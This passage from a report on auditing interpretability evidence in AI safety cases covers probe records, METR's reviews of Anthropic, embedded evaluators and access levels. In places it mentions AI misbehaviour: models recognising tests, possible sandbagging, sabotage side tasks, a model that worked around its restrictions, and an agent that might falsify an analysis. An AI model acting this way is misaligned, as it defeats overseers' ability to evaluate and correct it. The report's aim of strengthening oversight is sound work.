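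The chapter doesn't name interpretability either. It lists a lack of "explainability or transparency" among the sources of risk and says evaluation teams should have access to activations where appropriate. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks and model organisms but not probes or circuits. The list is open-ended, though, so a probe study that a company used to assess systemic risk would probably count as an evaluation and have to meet all three requirements.

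Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant evaluation results, explain how the company ran and scored each evaluation, and give at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The company must keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, longer than the FDA requires of a toxicology laboratory.

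Random samples make it harder for a company to show only flattering examples, but five are too few to check an error rate. If a probe gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, five random examples would contain no errors in 59 per cent of cases. The AI Office can ask for more. Neither Annex IV nor the code explicitly requires a plan dated before the analysis or a count of the analyses a company tried and abandoned.

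### What researchers have proposed

Lan and colleagues suggest checks for common mistakes in interpretability studies. Some apply to any method and others to a particular one:

| Method | Pitfall | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The explanation fails on broader data | Test it on altered inputs and on kinds of data left out of the analysis |
| Any | The researchers show only favourable examples | Use random or complete data and report failures |
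| Any | The study has no null model | Run the method on random networks or scrambled labels and confirm that the results get worse |
| Any | The evidence is only correlational | Alter the model's components and measure the effect |
| Probe | Readers mistake a correlation for a cause | Follow up with an intervention |
| Activation patching | The result depends on the comparison prompt | Use several sets of prompts and report how the result varies |
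| Sparse autoencoder | A feature stays inactive in some cases of the concept it supposedly represents | Measure the share of cases it catches |
| Steering | The effect weakens on unfamiliar data | Test on varied benchmarks |

These checks would catch many of the errors described in earlier sections, but they don't specify what counts as a pass. A developer could run one random network, see a slightly lower score and record the check as passed. Lan and colleagues warn against using such guidelines as a checklist because a study that passes may look more rigorous than it is. Regulators have treated GLP as a shortcut for judging quality, which suggests that the warning is justified.

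One proposal is a public website where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Software would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If somebody refuted an assumption, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. This would help a safety case that cites a dozen papers, but the site would need many active users and does not have them yet.

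Reporting standards for other kinds of AI testing are further along. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should report about benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons risks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The items to report include the exact model version, the number of test runs, the uncertainty of the results, any notable disagreements about what they mean, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a bad test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

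*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated which concrete results would have overturned its conclusions. For any single test, Google DeepMind's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting partial credit, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23.

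One of their examples shows why small details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later used a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, an improvement in a dangerous capability that the easier version had not shown. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not how the choice might affect the comparison. In fairness, the test's makers had not yet published their recommendation.

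All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they applied it to reports published before it existed, though they sent their grades to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, so the results may not describe current practice. Still, the missing information resembles the details that Anthropic's 2026 risk update left out about its steering experiment, such as how strongly the researchers had altered the activations.

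Much of STREAM would work for interpretability with little change, but its comparison with human experts would not, because there are no human scores for reading a model's activations. Comparisons with random networks and with a classifier that reads only the text would be more useful.

McCaslin and colleagues also mention audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025. An audit card describes the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the computing power and data available to the evaluators and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. This would help a reader interpret a clean result, since a two-day search without access to the training data is weaker evidence than a two-month search with full access. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers evaluations from design to documentation.

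### GLP's records applied to interpretability

None of these proposals covers everything that GLP requires of a toxicology laboratory. The table below adapts GLP's main records to an interpretability study. The last column gives the basis for each adaptation, which is sometimes only an analogy. The row on the model version includes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so people can use it to check that they have the same file.

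| GLP record | Interpretability record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Signed protocol | A plan dated before the main analysis, with the claim, the method and the result that would count against the claim | Mahale for the dated plan; McCaslin and colleagues for the result that would count against it |
| Identity and purity of each batch | The exact model version, a hash of its weights, and every difference from the deployed model | McCaslin and colleagues for the version; analogy for the rest |
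| Standard operating procedures, with old versions | Code, software versions, settings and random seeds | Mahale |
| Raw data | Every prompt and raw output, with the probe's score for each | Analogy; the European Commission's code asks only for samples |
| List of all studies, and submission of pilots | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | Mahale for failed runs; analogy for exploratory ones |
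| Signed changes to the protocol | A log of deviations, with the reason for each and whether the team had seen the results | Mahale for the log; analogy for signatures |
| Study director | One named person who signs the report and answers for its conclusion | The European Commission's Annex IV for signatures; analogy for having one person |
| Archive and reserve samples | Weights, probe, data and logs, kept for ten years after release | The European Commission's code for the period; analogy for keeping weights |

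Mahale's study of circuits shows that a lone researcher can keep most of these records. Mahale published a timestamped plan and drafted two versions of the abstract in advance, one for each possible outcome. Mahale logged later departures from the plan in an append-only file, noting whether each decision came before or after the relevant result. Mahale also reported the method that crashed and did not repair the software, because the software was part of what the study was testing. A script recalculates the main figures from the raw results, and another compares every number in the paper with the stored data.

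This record-keeping lets readers trust Mahale's figures, but it did not make the circuits more stable. A company would need to do slightly more than Mahale, because outsiders cannot see the dates in its private files. It could send a hash of its plan to an outside body before starting the analysis. The hash would not reveal the plan, but it would let the company prove later that the plan had not changed.

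Storing the raw data is a practical problem. A model with 80 layers might compute 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, stored at two bytes each. For 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, these activations would take up about 82 gigabytes per layer and 6.6 terabytes in total. Instead of storing them, a developer can keep the weights, prompts and code, and recompute the activations when somebody asks. Different hardware can give slightly different numbers, so the developer should also keep the original scores and state how large a discrepancy it would accept.

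### Models that change after the study

A finding needs an expiry condition because developers retrain models, give them new tools and change their instructions. The condition is an event or date after which nobody may rely on the finding until the developer has checked it again. For example, a deception probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of a model. If further training shifts those activations, the probe may miss deception in the new version without any sign that it has stopped working.

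The code of practice applies a version of this idea by requiring a company to update its report if something seriously undermines the original justification, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or better evaluation methods. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

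These conditions are too loose for a probe. Under the code, they depend on whether the model's capabilities, tendencies or uses have changed "materially", but a round of training could move the direction the probe reads while leaving all of these much the same. It would be safer for the finding to expire whenever the weights change at all. To renew it, the developer could rerun the known examples of deception on the new version and confirm that the probe still detects about as many, which would take much less work than a new study.

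### Analyses by AI agents

GLP assumes that people carry out a study and initial their entries. AI agents can now write the code for an interpretability study, run it and draft the report. Lan and colleagues also want agents to help audit studies by tracing the evidence behind each claim and rerunning the code, while people check the agents' output for invented material.

Agents make it easier to try many analyses and report the best one, which makes false positives from repeated testing more likely. A researcher might need a month for 20 attempts, while an agent could finish them overnight and mention only one in its summary. The developer should keep the complete log, including abandoned attempts, and record the agent's model version, instructions and tools.

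A named person still has to sign for the agent's work and record which parts they checked themselves. The developer should also disclose whether the agent is related to the model under study. A closely related agent might share the flaw being investigated, and in the worst case might falsify the analysis. A fixed program is usually the better choice for any step it can do. Mahale used one to turn circuits into statements because variation introduced by a language model would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

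### Weights that the developer cannot publish

Most readers can't repeat a study of a model whose weights are secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise for sensitive details in general, in which the developer gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that party. For an interpretability study, the statement should specify what the third party did, because rerunning the probe provides much stronger evidence than reading the developer's report. The hash of the weights would let the third party confirm that it had the right model.

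The developer can also publish its code and the results of applying the same method to an open model. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the method, but they still could not check the finding about the secret model.

Test prompts need some protection too. If a developer publishes all of them, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise the test. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example, redacted if necessary. The full set can stay in the archive for a regulator.

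### A record for one study

Suppose a developer wants to support the claim "the model does not represent this test as a test". In the test, the model works as an assistant in a simulated office and has an opportunity to switch off a security log. The developer trains a probe to tell tests from real use and runs it on transcripts of the office test. Every detail in this record is invented:

| Entry | Content |
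|---|---|
| Claim | "The model does not represent the office test as a test." The safety case relies on the model's good behaviour in this test, so the claim is load-bearing. |
| Plan | Dated 2 March, before anyone ran the probe on the office test. The main analysis uses layer 40. The claim fails if the probe flags more than 3 per cent of transcripts. The study is void if the probe catches fewer than 80 per cent of announced tests (see "Controls"). |
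| Model | Version 4.2, with a hash of its weights. The deployed model has the same weights but a longer system prompt. |
| Code and settings | A hash of the code, the software versions and random seeds, and the probe's weights and threshold. |
| Data | For training, 2,000 transcripts of real use and 2,000 from six other tests. For measuring false alarms, 1,000 more transcripts of real use. From the office test, 415 transcripts. The developer keeps them all and publishes one example. |
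| Controls | *Announced tests*, in which the system prompt told the model it was in a test: the probe caught 188 of 200. *Suspected tests*, in which the model eventually wrote that it might be in a test: the probe read only the text before that remark and caught 62 of 200. These came from kinds of test left out of training. *False alarms:* 10 of 1,000. *AUROC on new transcripts:* 0.91 for the probe, 0.83 for a classifier that read only the text, and at most 0.74 for 20 random networks. |
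| Main result | The probe flagged 6 of 400 transcripts (1.5 per cent). |
| All runs | 11 exploratory runs on other tests, then 30 planned analyses (five layers, two ways of choosing tokens, three seeds). In 26, the probe flagged 3 per cent of transcripts or fewer. In the other four, all at layer 60, it flagged 4 to 7 per cent. Two runs crashed, and the team repeated them. |
| Deviations | On 9 March, after seeing the results, the team excluded 15 transcripts that a software fault had cut short. Including them, the probe flagged 9 of 415 (2.2 per cent). |
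| AI assistance | An agent based on version 4.1 wrote the code and ran the analyses. The developer keeps its full log. A researcher repeated the main analysis with separately written code and read 50 transcripts. |
| Responsible person | The study's named lead, who signed the report on 14 March. |
| Archive | Weights, probe, data and logs, for ten years after release. An outside institute confirmed the hash of the weights and repeated the main analysis. |
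| Expiry | Any change to the weights or to the office test, or a newly published flaw in the method. Otherwise, six months after signing. |

The main result meets the criterion set in the plan, and the controls show roughly how much it can rule out. The probe flagged six of the 400 transcripts, whereas it would have flagged about 124 if the model had recognised the office test every time, as it did in the suspected tests. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the flagged share is about 3.2 per cent. After allowing for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of 31 per cent, recognition of this kind could be present in at most about (3.2 − 1)/(31 − 1), or 7 per cent, of transcripts. But the suspected tests include only recognition that the model went on to mention. If recognition that it never mentions looks different in the activations, the probe could miss much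 more of it.

A reviewer should also ask about the 15 excluded transcripts, which nobody outside the team would know about without the log of deviations. The probe flagged three of them (20 per cent), compared with 1.5 per cent of the rest. That could be chance, or the software fault could have made the simulation look artificial and led the model to recognise the test.

The results at layer 60 are a more serious problem, because four of the six analyses there flagged more transcripts than the plan allowed. The developer claims that the model does not represent the test as a test at any layer, and one sound detection would refute that. Counting agreement is therefore the wrong approach here, even though 26 of the 30 analyses (87 per cent) agree, which would satisfy the loosest of Mahale's three thresholds. The lead could honestly sign a narrower conclusion: "At layer 40, we found little sign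 that the model represents the office test as a test. At layer 60, most analyses found more signs than our plan allowed, and we have not explained why."

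## Who should check the evidence, and what access do they need?

Checking a record like the one for the office test involves three jobs. A records check compares the report with what the researchers did. A rerun repeats the analysis to see whether it gives the same result. An argument review examines whether the conclusion follows from the results. In the office example, a records check would reveal the excluded transcripts, a rerun would confirm how many the probe flagged, and an argument review would reveal the conflict with the results at layer 60.

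| Job | Documents | People | Model access and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records check | The dated plan, logs of every run, raw outputs, old versions of the code | Private interviews with the staff who did the work | Enough to confirm the hash of the weights |
| Rerun | Code, prompts, settings and random seeds | An engineer who can explain the code | Activations for a probe, or a way to alter them for a steering experiment, and the computing power to run it |
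| Argument review | The whole safety case, including evidence withheld from the public | Staff who can explain how much depends on each finding | Often none, though the reviewer's own tests help |

Reviewers can do all of these jobs without taking a copy of the weights, because the developer can run their code on its own computers. Rerunning a probe on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes fairly little computing power, because the model only has to process five million tokens once. Repeating a steering experiment takes more, because the model has to generate new responses both with and without the change to its activations.

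### What METR checked at Anthropic

The fullest public examples of outside checking come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including the 2025 pilot and a 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted Opus 4.6 report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's review took about three weeks.

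METR did part of a records check when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that the company had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR had managed to interview only one, whose account largely matched those answers.

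METR uncovered one mistake just by asking for more information. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR's request, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

METR found another error in a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and wrote that none believed it met that threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that five had at first answered otherwise. Anthropic contacted those five again and counted one as a no, though that person never directly answered the question. The error was small, but the survey was the main evidence for the claim, and METR could spot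 the error only because Anthropic had shared details of the follow-up.

METR's accounts of these reviews do not mention rerunning any of Anthropic's internal analyses, and the non-public evidence they list includes no activations. METR did run its own behavioural tests on the models. It also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on examples of misbehaviour that METR had collected, but dropped the idea because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into a new model.

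Reviewers can miss errors in experiments they don't rerun. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena. It later told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the report's other experiments. Outsiders have no better assurance about the interpretability results, which METR seems to have accepted as Anthropic described them.

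METR's argument review was more thorough. Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment, which included interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, and METR agreed. Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR marked its view of that claim as "Uncertain" because it thought the model might recognise artificial tests and knew the assessment had missed some milder misbehaviour.

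METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was more critical in its review of the section on automated research, where it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use. A regulator who learned only that METR agreed would get the wrong impression of Anthropic's evidence. Reviewers should therefore state separately whether the conclusion is true and whether the developer has shown it.

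### What the public could not see

METR dropped or downgraded some objections after Anthropic gave it explanations in private. For example, Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of tasks. A basic human check of those tasks reassured METR. Readers cannot examine most of the information that satisfied METR.

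Anthropic could also veto publication of the 2026 reviews. It did not do so, and METR says it reworded only one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review to protect confidential information. But a developer with a veto can block the review that matters most, and the public may never learn that it existed. Anthropic reduced the risk of a hidden review by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way.

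Selective disclosure can mislead readers even without a veto. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in it. The public statement was literally consistent with that figure, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

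### A review based on public documents

Reviewers can do useful work with much less access if they concentrate on the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end.

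DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these requirements. The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the damage came from privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, so a model with similar access might not need exceptional stealth.

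They also judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth to do harm in use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. The reviewers add that DeepMind tested the model's behaviour but concluded that it lacked dangerous internal capabilities. Interpretability methods might help to test that conclusion, if their sensitivity were known.

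The reviewers also could not tell from public documents whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as a research exercise. Nor could they tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers do not describe rerunning the tests, although DeepMind had made them public.

Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, so their list of faults is not a balanced estimate of the risk. Still, they found serious problems in the argument without seeing any activations. A regulator could ask for such a review first, and postpone an expensive rerun if the argument would fail whatever the result.

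### Internal audit

A developer's own staff can examine the activations, question colleagues and repeat an analysis with new code without creating a new security risk. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team already reviews the company's risk reports, and it gave METR drafts of its reviews. Sharing drafts is more openness than Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) requires of a laboratory's quality assurance unit.

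Internal auditors are not independent of the company, which pays them and decides what to do with their findings. They may also share its assumptions about which risks matter. GLP's rule that auditors must not work on the study they check would help with personal bias, but not with the company's interest in releasing a model. Internal audit therefore seems best suited to checking the records of every important study and catching errors early. An outside reviewer can then recheck a sample of the audited studies to see how many errors the auditors missed.

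### Evaluators invited by the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development, including while staff are already using the model. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument fits OpenAI's account of the model that repeatedly worked around its restrictions while only staff had access.

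Anthropic brought in six METR employees in October. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions, which removes the main weakness of the earlier reviews. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

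OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators, each with a defined task. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models try to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
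- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to versions of the model saved during training. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the models' internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

The fourth evaluator is Transluce, a research organisation that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the aim is to learn how well the tests capture behaviours such as deception.

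Goodfire's assignment comes closest to the checking that interpretability evidence needs, but Goodfire will also help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. If OpenAI later cites the improved model in a safety case, somebody else should check the interpretability evidence, because Goodfire would be judging its own work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

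Evaluators' dependence on developers for funding is a wider problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers either invite or hire evaluators, and control the terms in both cases. An evaluator that depends on one client has a reason not to disappoint it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

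Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges concludes that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point is the strongest, since a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. However, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic could have blocked the review, which is some evidence that these ties do not decide METR's findings.

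Developers can also influence a review by choosing its question. Before OpenAI released an open model in 2025, it asked METR to review its methods for testing whether criminals could make the model dangerous. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope. A reviewer of a deception probe could check the code thoroughly but never be allowed to ask why the company had chosen that probe. To address this, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or disprove.

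### Government institutes

A government institute does not depend on developers for its income and can compare models from competing companies, but it may still depend on developers for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an institute could rerun a probe if the developer had prepared the code and data. It would probably not have time to repeat a steering experiment, try other reasonable methods and test the whole analysis on models with planted flaws.

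An institute that can insist on access would be a better choice for checking the most important findings. But the British institute does not seek to impose requirements, and any government may have its own reasons to want a quick release or a delay. Institutes also compete with developers for a small number of interpretability researchers, so they could leave the records check to internal auditors and spend their own time on reruns.

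### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a state-licensed body that assesses AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate public or independent body decide which organisations qualify, check that they remain qualified, and judge whether their requests for information are reasonable. The IVO would record its plan before testing begins. If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

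They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a possible verdict, so that a company cannot improve its result by withholding data. This would work well for interpretability. If a developer let an IVO read its report on a deception probe but not run the probe, the IVO could accept the records and state that no independent party had confirmed the result. They would limit each verdict to the version and use of the system that the IVO assessed.

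To protect evaluators' independence, Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay into a common fund instead of paying evaluators directly. Part of the money would be reserved for second opinions when a company disputes a finding. This seems better than letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers, who could then compete by being lenient. Some of these authors work for evaluation organisations, which might benefit from such a system.

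Finding competent evaluators may be harder than funding them, because the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take. For interpretability, a licensing body could give each applicant a mixture of sound models and models with planted flaws, and publish how many of each the applicant identified correctly. Applicants would also need to show that they can review an argument, because a team that finds planted flaws may still overlook a claim that goes beyond its evidence.

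### What American laws require

Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The RAISE Act, which New York amended to follow SB 53 closely, does not require an outside audit either.

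Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, starts a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Participation is voluntary for companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also gives them a reason to want a lenient verdict.

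California passed a similar law, SB 813, in September. Organisations can apply to the state for IVO status by showing their expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to hire them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not name a body to approve them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

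An Illinois audit could become the first mandatory outside check on interpretability evidence in the United States if a developer relies on such evidence in its risk assessment.

### Access without giving away the model

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. They designed these for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the levels also fit interpretability fairly well:

- At **Access Level 1**, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. They cannot rerun any interpretability study.
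- At **Access Level 2**, they also get substantial information and limited access to internals, which can include activations. This is enough to rerun a probe.
- At **Access Level 3**, they get comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further. They could repeat a steering experiment or plant a flaw to measure sensitivity.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the third level of access may suit cases in which the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Those are the cases in which the safety argument depends on an interpretability finding. Outside evaluators now often get only the first level, sometimes with the model's written reasoning as well.

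Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting access. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Even limited access can reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Activations would reveal some of this directly, because the length of each list of activations is the model's width. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass useful knowledge from one to another.

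The simplest way to protect the model's weights is to keep both the evaluator and the model inside the company. METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment and workspace. Charnock and colleagues list further measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms for reading confidential documents, and logs of everything a visitor opens. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods" for its embedded assessors. These measures protect the weights well, but the evaluator still depends on computers that the company controls.

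A restricted interface can limit what leaves the company. For a probe, the evaluator could submit new conversations and receive one score for each, without seeing the activations. For a steering experiment, the evaluator could specify a layer, a direction and a strength, and receive the model's responses. The evaluator should be able to choose some of the conversations and test random directions for comparison, because rerunning only the developer's examples would miss the same problems the developer missed.

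The evaluator would still have to trust that the interface was connected to the right model, because a hash of the weights would not prove that the computer had used them to produce the scores. Zero-knowledge proofs might solve this by letting a company prove that it ran a stated computation on particular weights without revealing them. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let an evaluator's code run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient for large computations. Until then, an evaluator could watch the company's engineers load the model and confirm the hash on the spot.

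Secrecy about documents is easier to manage. Barrett and colleagues propose that developers always say when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the body that oversees IVOs, and publish a shorter statement of the result, the conditions of the assessment and its limitations. For an interpretability finding, those conditions should include which of the three jobs the reviewers did.

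## How strict should the standard be for different decisions?

The standard has to depend on what somebody wants to do with the finding. A researcher may lose a few days if a probe wrongly suggests deception, but a company could release a dangerous model if a probe wrongly suggests that it is honest. Requirements strict enough for a release decision would make early research very slow.

Safety engineers already use stricter standards for some parts of a system than for others. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a method for building and checking safety cases, points to industrial standards with "safety integrity levels" from 1 to 4 and "design assurance levels" from E to A. Not every part of a system needs the highest level, and Bloomfield and Rushby want the lower levels to be easier and cheaper to achieve.

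### What rises with the stakes

The table below applies the same idea to an interpretability finding.

| | Exploratory lead | One support among several | Load-bearing evidence for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What depends on it | What researchers examine next | How confident the developer is in a conclusion that would stand anyway | Whether the release is justified |
| Plan | None, but a log of every run | A dated plan for the main analysis | A dated plan, with proof of the date held outside the company |
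| Choice of method | Any | Several defensible analyses | Several, with an explanation of any conflict |
| Sensitivity | Reported as unknown | Measured on known examples | Measured in blind tests on several kinds of flaw |
| Outside check | None | A records check on a sample of studies | A rerun and an argument review before the decision |

A dated plan would hinder a researcher who does not yet know what to look for, but it becomes important once a developer cites the result and has a reason to prefer one outcome. Outside replication takes up the time of scarce experts, so it makes sense mainly where an error would change the decision. Measuring a method's sensitivity matters most when the safety case depends on its findings, because no other evidence in the case would make up for a hazard that the method missed.

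Developers have an incentive to call a finding supplementary, because the label lets them avoid the standard in the last column. A reviewer can test the label by removing the finding and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The reviewer should remove all findings that share a weakness at once. If five deception probes were trained on the same role-play data, the conclusion may still hold when any one of them is removed, but a flaw in that data would invalidate all five.

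The label also depends on the claim. Anthropic's steering experiment was load-bearing for its claim about extreme situations but not for its overall verdict on Mythos Preview, so the last column would apply only to the narrower claim.

### How medicine separates evidence from advice

Doctors who write treatment guidelines face a similar problem, and most of them use a system called GRADE. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, more than 100 organisations endorse it. Reviewers rate the evidence on each outcome at one of four levels. "High" means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably very different.

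Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and observational evidence starts with a low one. Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons: bias in the studies, imprecise estimates, inconsistent results, indirect evidence and signs that some studies went unpublished. They occasionally raise it, for example when the effect is very large. The overall rating is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, so strong evidence on a minor outcome can't make up for weak evidence on a major one.

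Tests on planted flaws are indirect evidence about natural ones. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) would generally lower the rating of evidence from animals by two levels when the question is about people. Evidence from AI model organisms, which are models with planted flaws, may deserve a smaller reduction because a developer can make one from the model it wants to release. But making no reduction would be hard to defend.

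GRADE's most useful idea is to judge the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. *GRADE guidelines 15 going from evidence to recommendation* quotes a slogan for this, "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions". Schünemann and colleagues describe high-quality trials in which adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extended the lives of some lung cancer patients by a few months but also caused more harm. A panel may recommend the combination only weakly, because patients will differ about whether the extra months are worth the added harm.

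In a trial, Barrett and colleagues imagined a company called RobotCorp that makes robots for shared workspaces and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming covers only severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues take to mean harm above $1 billion. RobotCorp wants to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, so the same evidence might satisfy Google DeepMind but be of little use to RobotCorp.

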